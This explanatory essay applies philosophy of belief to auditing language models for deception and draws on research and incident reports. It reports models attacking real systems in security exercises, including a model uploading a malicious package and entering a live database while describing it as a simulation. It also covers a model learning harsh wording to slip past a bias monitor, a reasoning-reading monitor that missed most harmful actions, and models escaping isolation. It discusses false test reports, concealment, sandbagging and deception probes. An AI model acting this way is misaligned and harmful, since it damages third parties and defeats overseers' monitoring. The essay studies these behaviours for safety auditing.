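The same behaviour can fit more than one level. Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training data rewarded favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide what it was doing, or it may just have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but they say it would take further experiments to find out.

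### Role-play and changed beliefs

Researchers often get a model to deceive by putting it in a story. One prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as an agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows there has been a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, but surrounded its answer with descriptions of its own rigid posture and racing pulse. MASK would count this as dishonest. Smith and colleagues think Gemini treated the prompt as a fiction exercise, and an actor who speaks a false line isn't trying to fool the audience. When they asked Gemini who was likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

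Their most detailed case study concerns a model's identity. They wanted an example of a model lying about something simple, with nothing in the text to reveal the lie. They gave Gemini a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) stating that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, and Gemini told users that it was Qwen. This looks like a lie, since Gemini says that it is Gemini when it doesn't have the prompt.

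The researchers then told Gemini that it could stop role-playing and asked it to describe itself. The model almost always dropped its character and identified itself as Gemini after a MASK prompt, but after the Qwen prompt it usually kept saying it was Qwen. It then called itself Gemini again only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or after contrived prompts like the ones people use to break a model's safety training.

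Gemini may simply have been obeying its system prompt. To test this, the researchers changed the prompt to "Pretend you are Qwen", and the invitation to stop role-playing then worked. It also worked when the prompt assigned an obviously fictional or implausible identity. Models rated the plain Qwen prompts as much more plausible than the MASK ones. Smith and colleagues conclude that a plausible statement about Gemini's identity changes what Gemini believes, so its answer is false but sincere. If they are right, a researcher who used these answers as examples of lying would be training a probe on honest mistakes.

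The evidence doesn't fully rule out obedience as an explanation. "Pretend you are Qwen" and "You are Qwen" give different instructions as well as implying different things about the world. An obedient model might take "pretend" as permission to stop when a user says so, and "You are Qwen" as an order to continue. Smith and colleagues also caution that the result may be specific to these models.

### Why animals are easier

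Animal researchers also have trouble telling strategies from reflexes, but they usually know roughly what an animal wants, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating explain much of what animals do. They can then infer its beliefs from its actions. Nobody has a comparable list of desires for language models. Smith and colleagues compare the obvious candidate, reducing training error, to saying that animals want to maximise their genetic fitness, which isn't something animals think about. Without known desires, researchers have to infer both beliefs and desires from actions, and many combinations will fit those actions.

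Beliefs are also less stable in models. An experimenter can hide food from a dog without changing the dog's other beliefs. A sentence added to a model's prompt might change its beliefs, start a role-play or give it a reason to lie, and the resulting text may look the same in all three cases.

Models that only chat also have few ways to act except by producing more text. The best evidence that people are lying is an action that conflicts with what they said, such as quietly selling shares they have just recommended. If a chat model contradicts itself, it is unclear which statement, if either, reflects its belief. Smith and colleagues are therefore more hopeful about studying models that can take actions, such as coding agents, although they warn that an agent's behaviour also has more rival explanations.

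### What no evidence would settle

Some questions about what a person believes might have no answer, even with unlimited evidence. Smith and colleagues imagine someone who arrives at work without a keycard and says it's at home. Several beliefs would fit this, such as that the keycard is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere flat, and there may be no further fact about which one the person holds.

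The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that translation has the same problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes two arguments he gave that meaning and reference are indeterminate. The first is about single words. In Quine's example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part", because the two are always present together. Asking "Is this the same gavagai as that?" doesn't help unless the linguist has already translated "same", and translating that word differently can make either meaning fit the speaker's answers. The second argument is about whole sentences. Two translation manuals could both fit everything that speakers are disposed to say and still disagree, and Quine concluded that neither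 would then be the uniquely correct one.

This kind of indeterminacy is mostly harmless for an auditor. If two descriptions of a model's beliefs predict the same behaviour in all circumstances, no safety decision depends on choosing between them. The danger is that an auditor will treat two descriptions as equivalent because they have predicted the same behaviour in every test so far, when they would predict different behaviour elsewhere.

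### What Claude believed in the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed three of the incidents mentioned earlier, in which Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises. Their prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Anthropic at first suggested that the models attacked because they believed the targets were simulated, as they had written in their chains of thought. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that withdrew this explanation, along with its warning about relying on stated reasoning alone.

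In the most serious incident in the assessment, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's live database. During the incident, the model mostly described its surroundings as a simulation.

To test this description, Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to the upload, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers, but the figure soon fell to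 around 15%. When it admitted some chance of harm and was asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

In the most informative tests, researchers edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. Anthropic ran these tests for Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and an unreleased research model. The research model had broken into a stranger's system and stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

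| Model | Edit to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | It said so, or allowed for it, in 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before (45%) |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet | It never uploaded by the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of reruns |
| Research model | Replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one | It backed off in 0% of reruns, down from 5.5% |
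| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | It backed off in 100% of reruns |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was an established business | It acted against the target in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner saying that access wasn't permitted | It acted in 23%, mostly by just reading pages or data |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note forbidding access | It acted in 0% |

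The intentional stance predicts Opus 4.7's behaviour well. The model had already written that its target was real, so further proof made no difference, as the stance would predict. It also assumed that it had permission, and it stopped when that assumption became untenable. Saying that the model believed it was authorised therefore predicts behaviour that nobody had seen when Anthropic formed that hypothesis. But the belief was poorly grounded. When researchers asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it didn't.

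Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. Dennett's rule about available truths suggests that it should have known the systems were real, but the prompt had told it that it had no internet access, which could explain a false belief. If it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, strong evidence to the contrary should have made it more cautious, but the evidence changed only what it wrote. On the other hand, a model indifferent to real harm wouldn't have abandoned its original route when a single line settled whether the systems were real.

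Another experiment suggests neither belief nor indifference fully explains the model's behaviour. When researchers reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped immediately in 90% of reruns. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, and the behaviour looks more like a conditioned habit of continuing than a considered decision.

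Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the descriptions indicated that something was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can make things up. Descriptions of the model's answers to later questions sometimes mentioned "building a justification for continuing", but they might only have summarised the text, in which the model argued that it could continue.

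The assessment reports that Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The question had practical consequences for monitoring. One of the company's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning along with its actions, flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, because it judged the activity harmless based on the reasoning's references to a simulation. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

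### When two attributions fit every test

Anthropic built simulated versions of the exercise to test its newer models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

Two descriptions of the newer models fit this result. The models may avoid harming real people but act without this restraint in simulations. Or they may aim to finish the task, and accept that they are in a simulation whenever this lets them continue. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour in any test that the model can recognise as a simulation. But if a deployed model has mixed evidence about whether a server is real, the first description predicts that it will check or stop, and the second that it will attack.

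More tests of the same kind can't help. If *H*₁ and *H*₂ are the two descriptions and both give the test results the same probability, then by Bayes' theorem

*P*(*H*₁ | results) / *P*(*H*₂ | results) = *P*(*H*₁) / *P*(*H*₂)

The auditor ends up exactly as uncertain between them as before, after ten runs or ten thousand.

A follower of Dennett can reply that this isn't a case of Quine's indeterminacy. The pattern that makes up a belief or goal includes what the model would do in situations that haven't occurred, so the two descriptions pick out different patterns and at most one is right. This is a good reply, but it means the auditor has observed only a sample of the relevant pattern. To choose between the descriptions, the auditor needs a reason beyond the observed behaviour to expect the pattern to continue one way rather than the other.

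More varied tests can provide such a reason, as Anthropic's reruns did, but it is hard to make a test realistic without putting real people at risk. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. A model's training history is another source of evidence. Anthropic's September assessment found that Mythos 5 had occasionally excused reckless behaviour during training on the grounds that it was in a simulation, which was usually true. Anthropic suggests that so much simulated training may bias models towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. Finally, the auditor can look for the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

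### The representationalist reply

Representationalists hold that believing something requires an internal state that represents it and plays the right role in producing behaviour. Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, argues on similar grounds that behavioural definitions of deception are inadequate. These definitions don't consistently separate deception from error, and they give interpretability researchers little idea of what to look for inside a model. Skilled deception may also look exactly like honesty.

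Thormann proposes simplified versions of belief and desire, called g-beliefs and g-desires, that should be less controversial to attribute to AI systems. Write *B*(*p*) for a state of g-believing *p*, and *D*(*q*) for a state of g-desiring *q*. A system has such states if:

1. *B*(*p*) and *D*(*q*) together have the function of causing behaviour that tends to bring about *q* if *p* is true;
2. the system can combine either state with a sufficiently different version of the other, and this causes different behaviour.

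A state has this function if it exists because it was useful in training or because a designer intended it. The second condition excludes an animal's alarm call that always triggers the same escape, because the call's information about the predator can't vary separately from its instruction to flee. A thermostat qualifies in a very limited way, since its temperature reading and its target can vary separately.

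For the false test report, an auditor would look for a state representing that two tests failed and another representing the aim of having the user think they passed. The auditor would then change each state separately to see whether the report changed. The definition also allows for sincere errors. Thormann suggests that training a model to satisfy users might give it the false g-belief that all users' ideas are brilliant, in which case its praise wouldn't be deceptive.

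If auditors know which states produced the behaviour in tests, they can check whether the same states are present in deployment before the model acts, which they can't do with only a record of past behaviour. They still have to study behaviour, because a state counts as a g-belief only through its effects on what the system does. Thormann notes that the definition of a g-belief could be rephrased to suit interpretationists like Dennett, and some interpretationists already count a system's internal computation as part of what they have to interpret. Smith and colleagues also concede that explicitly representing something may be enough for believing it, though they deny that it is necessary.

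The two sides would still disagree about some cases. Suppose auditors found that a state representing Mythos 5's surroundings as real was active while the model wrote "simulation". A representationalist might say the model knew its surroundings were real. Dennett would ask what that attribution predicts. The auditors could strengthen the state by steering and see whether the model stopped what it was doing. If it did, both sides could accept that the state was working as a belief. If it didn't, the model might not have been using the state, or it might have known the systems were real and not cared.

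To separate those two possibilities, auditors need a choice where it matters, for some reason other than harm, whether the environment is real. Mythos 5 faced such a choice during the incident, when it entered a well-known test card number that works only on practice systems at a real online checkout. A model that believed the page was simulated would do this. But trying the number had no downside for the model, so it might have done the same without that belief.

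## The view that belief and goal talk should be dropped for models

Eliminativists think the words "belief" and "goal" refer to nothing in a model, whereas the views discussed so far disagree only about what they refer to. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, but they stopped asking how much of it a candle contained once they had a better theory. Eliminativists would likewise drop the question of whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation.

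### Everyday psychology as a theory

The best-known case for eliminativism is *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (Churchland, 1981), which is about people rather than machines. Churchland argues that everyday psychology is a theory, although we apply its laws so easily that we don't notice them. One of the laws is roughly this:

If someone wants *p*, believes that *q* would bring about *p*, and can bring about *q*, they will do so unless they have conflicting desires or a better plan.

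This psychological law has the same form as the gas law, which gives a gas's temperature from its pressure, volume and quantity, except that it relates sentences instead of numbers. Churchland holds that the terms in both laws get their meaning from the laws they appear in. If the laws are badly wrong, the terms may not describe anything.

Churchland thinks everyday psychology has a poor record. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how people catch a ball. It has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and it used to cover much more, since people once explained the wind by its anger and the moon by its jealousy. It also fits badly with the rest of science. Churchland concludes only that everyday psychology is a serious candidate for elimination.

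Churchland answers two common replies to eliminativism, both of which assume the theory in dispute. The first is that "belief" names a role that many different mechanisms could fill. Churchland compares this to a defense of alchemy. Alchemists explained the shine of metals by a spirit called mercury, and a defender could have said that being "ensouled by mercury" just means being disposed to shine, to melt when heated and so on, whatever the metal is made of. That would have protected alchemy from refutation without making it a good theory. The second reply is that eliminativism refutes itself, because nobody could believe it if there were no beliefs. Churchland compares this to telling someone who denies the existence of a vital spirit that they must be dead.

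Some of Churchland's complaints also apply to models. For example, everyday psychology doesn't obviously explain why a reminder about permitted systems worked so much less well on Mythos 5 when it came three turns earlier. However, Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs. In general, the more capable the model, the better they could predict its outputs from a belief they had inferred. Churchland could reply that everyday psychology also predicts people fairly well despite its flaws, but the theory doesn't seem to be in decline if it works better as models improve.

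### Sixteen propositions in one network

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) give a more specific argument, based on how neural networks store information. They argue that if human memory works like a certain kind of network, then people have no beliefs, but they take no position on whether it does.

Their first premise is that everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate, meaningful and individually causal, a combination they call propositional modularity. Beliefs are separate because a person can lose one and keep the rest, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. They are meaningful because a belief's effects depend on what it is about. Ramsey and colleagues use an example about Inspector Clouseau to show that beliefs are individually causal. A butler says he spent the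 night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, so he concludes that the butler is lying. We assume there is a fact about whether Clouseau reached this conclusion by thinking of the hotel, the train or both.

Auditors assume the same thing when they ask whether a model reported a pass because its user wanted to ship or because the model misread the log.

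The second premise is that some networks contain nothing like this. Ramsey and colleagues trained a small one, Network A, to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). They coded each proposition as 16 binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for the attribute. These fed into four hidden units, each of which computes something like

*h* = *s*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*x*₁₆ + *b*)

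where the *x*'s are the digits, the *w*'s are connection weights, *b* is an offset called a bias, and *s* squashes the total into a fixed range. A single output unit combines the four results in the same way. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

The network has 68 weights and 5 biases, and no group of them stores "Dogs have fur". The weights attached to the digits for "fur" also help produce the answer about cats, and every hidden unit contributes to every answer. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether one stored proposition, rather than another, caused a given output.

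They then trained Network B on the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, with no pattern that corresponded to the extra proposition. If the propositions were stored separately, Network B should have looked like Network A with one item added. Any number of networks could be trained to classify "Dogs have fur" correctly, and a description of their weights might reveal nothing else they have in common. If so, knowing how one model stores a fact would not help an auditor find the same fact in another.

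If human memory is like this, nothing in it is separate, meaningful and individually causal, so nothing in it is a belief. Ramsey and colleagues recognise that this last step needs defending, because a bad theory can still be about real things. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but the planets he described exist. They propose asking whether the new theory contains anything similar enough to identify with the old theory's objects, and admit that the answer is a judgment call. The philosopher William Lycan is much more lenient and expects "belief" to turn out to refer to some information-bearing inner state with only a few of the properties we usually give beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues object that this standard would also let us say that phlogiston exists and is oxygen.

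Critics suggested that Network A's beliefs might be the patterns across its hidden units while it processes propositions. But each pattern disappears when the next input arrives, whereas you have presumably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when you weren't thinking about it. Critics also suggested that the beliefs might be the network's lasting dispositions to produce those patterns. Ramsey and colleagues replied that these dispositions all depend on the same weights, so one can't be active while another is idle. They found it hardest to answer the objection that a network might store propositions separately in some unnoticed way. They had no argument against this and accepted that such a discovery would seriously undermine their case, but thought critics had to show that it was likely.

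### Editing one fact at a time

Researchers have since found something like separate storage in language models. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) describes the best-known example, a 2022 study by Meng and colleagues. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and corrupted its activations until it no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the activations piece by piece and found that those in certain middle layers brought the answer back. When they rewrote some of the weights in those layers to change the tower's location to another city, the model also gave the new answer to reworded questions. If the new city was Berlin, for example, it would say that you pass the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the Eiffel Tower. Most unrelated facts stayed the same.

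This is close to what happened to Henry, who lost one belief and kept the rest. Traits can also be adjusted; Wang and colleagues increased or suppressed GPT-4o's misaligned behaviour by steering a single feature.

But some of Meng and colleagues' edits failed to carry over to reworded questions, and some affected unrelated facts. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that editing other places in the model worked about as well as editing the place where the tracing method had located the fact. The model may store the fact in several places, or an edit may override the old answer without changing the stored fact. Steering has similar problems. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that steering a model's beliefs typically works in only one or a few layers, and that behaviour can change suddenly once the steering strength passes a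 threshold.

Budding draws on the philosopher Martin Davies to say what the successful edits show. Suppose two networks both answer "Paris" to every question about the Eiffel Tower. One has memorised each question separately. In the other, a single internal component contributes to all the answers, so changing that component changes them all. Davies would say that only the second network could have tacit knowledge of where the tower is. The full account has three conditions:

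1. the network's inputs and outputs have meanings;
2. inputs that are related in meaning share a common cause inside the network;
3. those inputs have some property in common that brings the shared cause into play.

Davies thought that networks with distributed storage fail the third condition, because they represent "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding proposes a weaker version, which a language model meets if it places related inputs close together in its activation space. By that standard, Budding argues, Meng and colleagues' results are good preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge.

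Davies uses "tacit" in almost the opposite sense from Smith's discussion of Dennett, where tacit knowledge shows in what a system does but isn't stored as a separate item. For Davies, tacit knowledge requires an internal common cause, which an auditor could hope to find and change. Budding leaves open whether this is knowledge in any stronger sense, so an eliminativist could accept the mechanism without calling it knowledge.

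These results weaken the 1990 argument as applied to language models, but mainly for simple facts. Budding notes that Meng and colleagues studied an early model, GPT-J, and the location of a landmark is much simpler than an aim such as getting a user to think the tests passed.

Language models also have a long context, which Network A lacked. The failed tests are usually in a log that the model has just read, and its plans may be in its own chain of thought. An auditor can delete one sentence from either, leave the rest, and run the model again. The auditor can therefore ask Clouseau's question of a model, at least about those sentences. But a sentence in the context isn't automatically a belief, as Mythos 5's repeated references to a simulation showed.

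### Four mistakes in deception research

Even if models have separate internal items, researchers may be too quick to infer beliefs and goals from what models do. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and doesn't admit it. This looks like deceit, but the system didn't choose the false report to mislead anyone.

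Shkolnikov describes four mistakes that experiments on deception need to rule out:

| Mistake | The faulty inference | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | The model reports an earlier choice or reason, so it must have had one at the time | Compare with runs where the choice was already in the context |
| Selection misattribution | The model gave a false answer, so it preferred that answer | Look at the probabilities before the software picks a word |
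| Utility misattribution | The model prefers a false answer, so it does so because misleading someone is useful | Vary what the listener knows and who gains from the lie |
| Emergence misattribution | The model acts deceptively, so it came up with the strategy or goal itself | Compare prompts that supply the strategy with prompts that don't |

Shkolnikov tested for each mistake in two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In the first experiment, the prompt told the model to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so the model was in the same internal state and couldn't have chosen differently between runs. Yet when the experimenter later asked which option it had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt had assigned it a secret choice, it gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. So a model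 that gives inconsistent answers about a secret may never have had one.

The selection experiment asked yes-or-no questions about an equipment log. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software usually picks one partly at random. In most cases the software's settings ruled out the less likely answer. Where they didn't, about one answer in five was false, including cases where the model had given the true answer the higher probability. Users get a false answer whether the error comes from the model's probabilities or from the random pick. The source matters more to whoever has to fix the problem, because changing the software's settings is much easier than retraining the model.

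The last two experiments adapted a well-known scenario in which a model plays a trading system called Alpha. Alpha has traded on a confidential tip, and its manager, Amy, asks about it. Shkolnikov measured the preference for concealment as

*q* = *P*(*D*) / (*P*(*D*) + *P*(*T*))

where *P*(*D*) and *P*(*T*) are the probabilities of the deceptive and truthful answers. If Amy didn't already know about the tip, *q* was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen than if she did. The size of the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question. For Gemma it was 59 points when the question was framed positively and 8 when it was framed negatively. This is real evidence that what the listener knows affects the answer, which is part of what deception requires. A follow-up failed to establish that the models were responding to how far the answer would change Amy's beliefs.

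Telling Alpha to maximise returns also increased concealment, even when concealment would lose the money. A model simply pursuing the stated goal would have concealed less in that case. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because the models often failed checks on whether they understood the payoffs.

In the final experiment, one prompt gave Alpha a goal and a reason to conceal the tip, and another also told it to present the trade as the result of public analysis. The added instruction raised *q* by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. This is unsurprising, since an instruction to conceal something should have more effect than a motive to conceal it. Shkolnikov accepts that the result doesn't rule out models working out deceptive strategies for themselves.

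The broader conclusion is that deceptive behaviour, even with evidence of a deceptive mechanism, doesn't establish a goal intrinsic to the model. Prompts, training data or the software around the model could have supplied the goal. In July 2026, for instance, models taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their intended isolation and compromised outside systems. The prompt had given them the objective, and the surrounding software kept prompting them to continue. Shkolnikov counts this as strong evidence of a control risk but not of malicious or deceptive agency.

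Shkolnikov is right that these experiments don't identify where a goal came from. But if training counts as an outside source, it's hard to see what could, because training shapes everything a model does. People also get many of their goals from their genes and upbringing. For an auditor, a goal's origin usually matters less than whether it persists. Researchers have deliberately trained deceptive behaviour into models and found that it survived later safety training. Such a model would be dangerous even though the researchers know where the behaviour came from.

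### Do failed lie detectors show that models lack beliefs?

Shkolnikov isn't an eliminativist, and allows that models may have belief-like representations. Levinstein and Herrmann aren't eliminativists either, though their criticism of lie detectors might seem to support eliminativism. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), they rebuilt a probe that earlier researchers had designed to read a model's beliefs from its activations. They trained the probe on activations from Meta's LLaMA 30b for true and false statements about subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements. On scientific facts, which weren't in its training data, the probe was right 81–83% of the time, depending on the layer.

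Then they negated some of the statements, for example by changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. If the probe were reading coherent beliefs, its probabilities for a statement and its negation should roughly satisfy

*P*(*φ*) + *P*(not *φ*) = 1

Training on the original scientific facts and on 550 negated statements about companies raised accuracy only to 53–60%. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probe had probably learned something that correlated with truth in its training examples. The second method they tested also failed to generalise.

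Levinstein and Herrmann don't accept the explanation an eliminativist might give for the probes' failure, that there were no beliefs to find. They also reject arguments that models can't have beliefs because they only learn to predict text, since a system may need to track the truth to do something else well. Whether language models track the truth is largely an empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the argument from next-word training, and the claim that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain what models do.

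The criticism also led to better experiments. According to Williams and colleagues, later researchers built new sets of statements to address the problem with generalisation, and intervened on the representations they found to check that the model used them. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), the same two philosophers propose conditions for counting a representation as belief-like, which it can meet by degrees. This somewhat weakens the case for eliminativism. Ramsey and colleagues leave it to judgment how much a network's states must differ from beliefs before we should say it has no beliefs. An auditor may not need to settle that, because a representation that meets most of the conditions could be useful whether or not it counts as a belief.

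Lie detectors are still unreliable enough to justify some caution about what they measure. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) presents a newer method for finding knowledge that a model won't reveal. Its experiments include a model trained to evade the method, and it recommends using the result alongside other checks in an audit.

### What an eliminativist audit would report

An eliminativist auditor would report the conditions under which a model made false statements about the failed tests, and what changed when the auditor intervened, without saying that the model intended to deceive its user. For example, the auditor might record that the model reported a pass in 40% of runs when the user couldn't see the log and in 5% when the user could. The auditor might add that suppressing a certain feature reduced the rate from 40% to 10% when the user couldn't see the log. Shkolnikov's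 results already have roughly this form.

Reports like this are easier to check than claims about intentions, and they preserve details that a mental description might omit. For example, "Gemma wants to conceal the tip from Amy" leaves out that the effect of Amy's ignorance was about seven times larger under one framing of the question than under the other. The eliminativist could still use probes and steering, but only to predict and change outputs.

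Williams and colleagues discuss the similar option of weakening the definition of deception, so that a model might count as deceptive if it persistently gave misleading answers in situations where users would predictably misunderstand them. They object that anyone hoping to detect deception from a model's internals needs a richer definition, which includes the model's internal states as well as its effects on users. The eliminativist can fairly answer that misleading outputs have internal causes, whether or not those causes are intentions. But this leaves the auditor with no obvious way to distinguish deception from honest error, and the two need different remedies.

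A list of measured effects is also harder to apply to new situations. Someone who takes the intentional stance can predict that a model that wants to hide failures will also delete an incriminating log, even if nobody has tested that. An eliminativist needs another theory to make that prediction and doesn't yet have one, whereas chemists had a better account of burning when they gave up phlogiston.

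The strongest practical reply is that the risk is stated in terms of goals and beliefs. Shkolnikov argues that a deceptive model with real agency is especially dangerous because it could have a persistent objective and hide it throughout testing, even when the prompts and test conditions changed. An auditor who refuses to talk about objectives still has to look for whatever would cause this behaviour. The eliminativist could describe the cause as an internal state that persists across prompts, steers varied actions towards the same harmful result, and has less influence on behaviour when there are signs of a test, but that is close to a definition of a hidden goal. Lycan would call this state a goal, and an eliminativist who disagreed would have to say which important property of goals it lacks.

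## Does one internal state stand behind each safety word?

Researchers can test whether behaviours that share a safety word also share an internal state. For example, they can check whether a probe or steering direction made for lies a model told on instruction also works for lies it told to please a user. The results suggest that different kinds of lying share some internal structure but also differ a good deal, while the results for sycophancy depend partly on the model.

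### What the tests can show

Most of these experiments measure transfer, which means training a probe on one kind of behaviour and trying it on another. Researchers usually report the probe's AUROC. This is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen deceptive answer *d* a higher score *s* than a randomly chosen honest answer *h*:

AUROC = *P*(*s*(*d*) > *s*(*h*))

A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe well below 0.5 tends to rank the answers backwards.

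If a probe trained to detect one behaviour also detects another, this suggests that the two have something in common inside the model, though it may be incidental, such as similar wording. If the probe fails to detect the second behaviour, the two may still have something in common. With thousands of dimensions and only a few hundred training examples, many different boundaries can separate the examples, and the one the probe finds may depend on a quirk of the examples rather than on a category the model uses.

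Researchers also compare directions by their cosine, which is 1 if two directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine close to 0, so even 0.5 is a substantial overlap.

Finally, they derive a steering direction from one behaviour and test whether it changes another. If it does, the direction causally influences both, but the two behaviours needn't be the same thing. For example, lack of sleep makes people both irritable and forgetful, though these are different problems.

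### Lying and deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues produced encouraging early evidence for a single deception state. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person while making simple factual statements, and trained a probe to tell which instruction it had received (described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). The probe then scored above 0.96 on much more serious cases, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on a safety test. But it sometimes flagged completely honest answers, and later researchers found that it often flagged fiction and role-play too.

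Natarajan and colleagues tried the same recipe on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B, and the original probe averaged only 0.689. They then wrote 57 other pairs of instructions. Some targeted particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure, and others only varied the phrasing. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer 2.7%. The best all-round probe averaged 0.721, while picking the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The largest gain was on a part of the MASK honesty benchmark, where the original probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, and one trained on lying under pressure scored 0.697.

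Natarajan and colleagues picked the specialised probes after seeing the results, and the best of many probes will look good partly by luck. They also report that, on synthetic data, probes matched to a known type of deception often beat the original probe. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So the activations nearly always separated deceptive answers from honest ones within a dataset, but no general probe separated them well on every dataset. There might be several states behind deception, or one shared state that the training examples failed to pick out.

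Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both are partly true. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to separate true statements from false ones about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. These probes failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lying, where the model had changed its answer to a science question to match that of a user who claimed expertise. Yet a probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them, so poor transfer between pairs of datasets didn't rule out a shared boundary.

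A shared boundary isn't strong evidence for a shared state, though. You could probably train one probe to detect text that is either in French or about bicycles by adding a direction for French to a direction for bicycles. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general truth direction may likewise be a sum of more specific ones. They steered the smaller Llama 3.1 8B along both kinds of direction while it answered 1,024 factual questions. Most of the specific directions slightly increased its preference for the correct answer, while the general one slightly reduced it. The effects were small, and a test of factual questions favours directions learned from facts.

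They also found that the ordinary cosine can be misleading. Activations vary a lot in fewer than 100 of the model's 8,192 dimensions, so two directions can look different because of dimensions that hardly matter. They therefore weighted the comparison by Σ, a matrix that describes how the activations vary together:

cos_Σ(*w*₁, *w*₂) = *w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂ / √(*w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₁ × *w*₂ᵀΣ*w*₂)

This explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A low ordinary cosine between two kinds of deception is therefore weak evidence that the model treats them differently.

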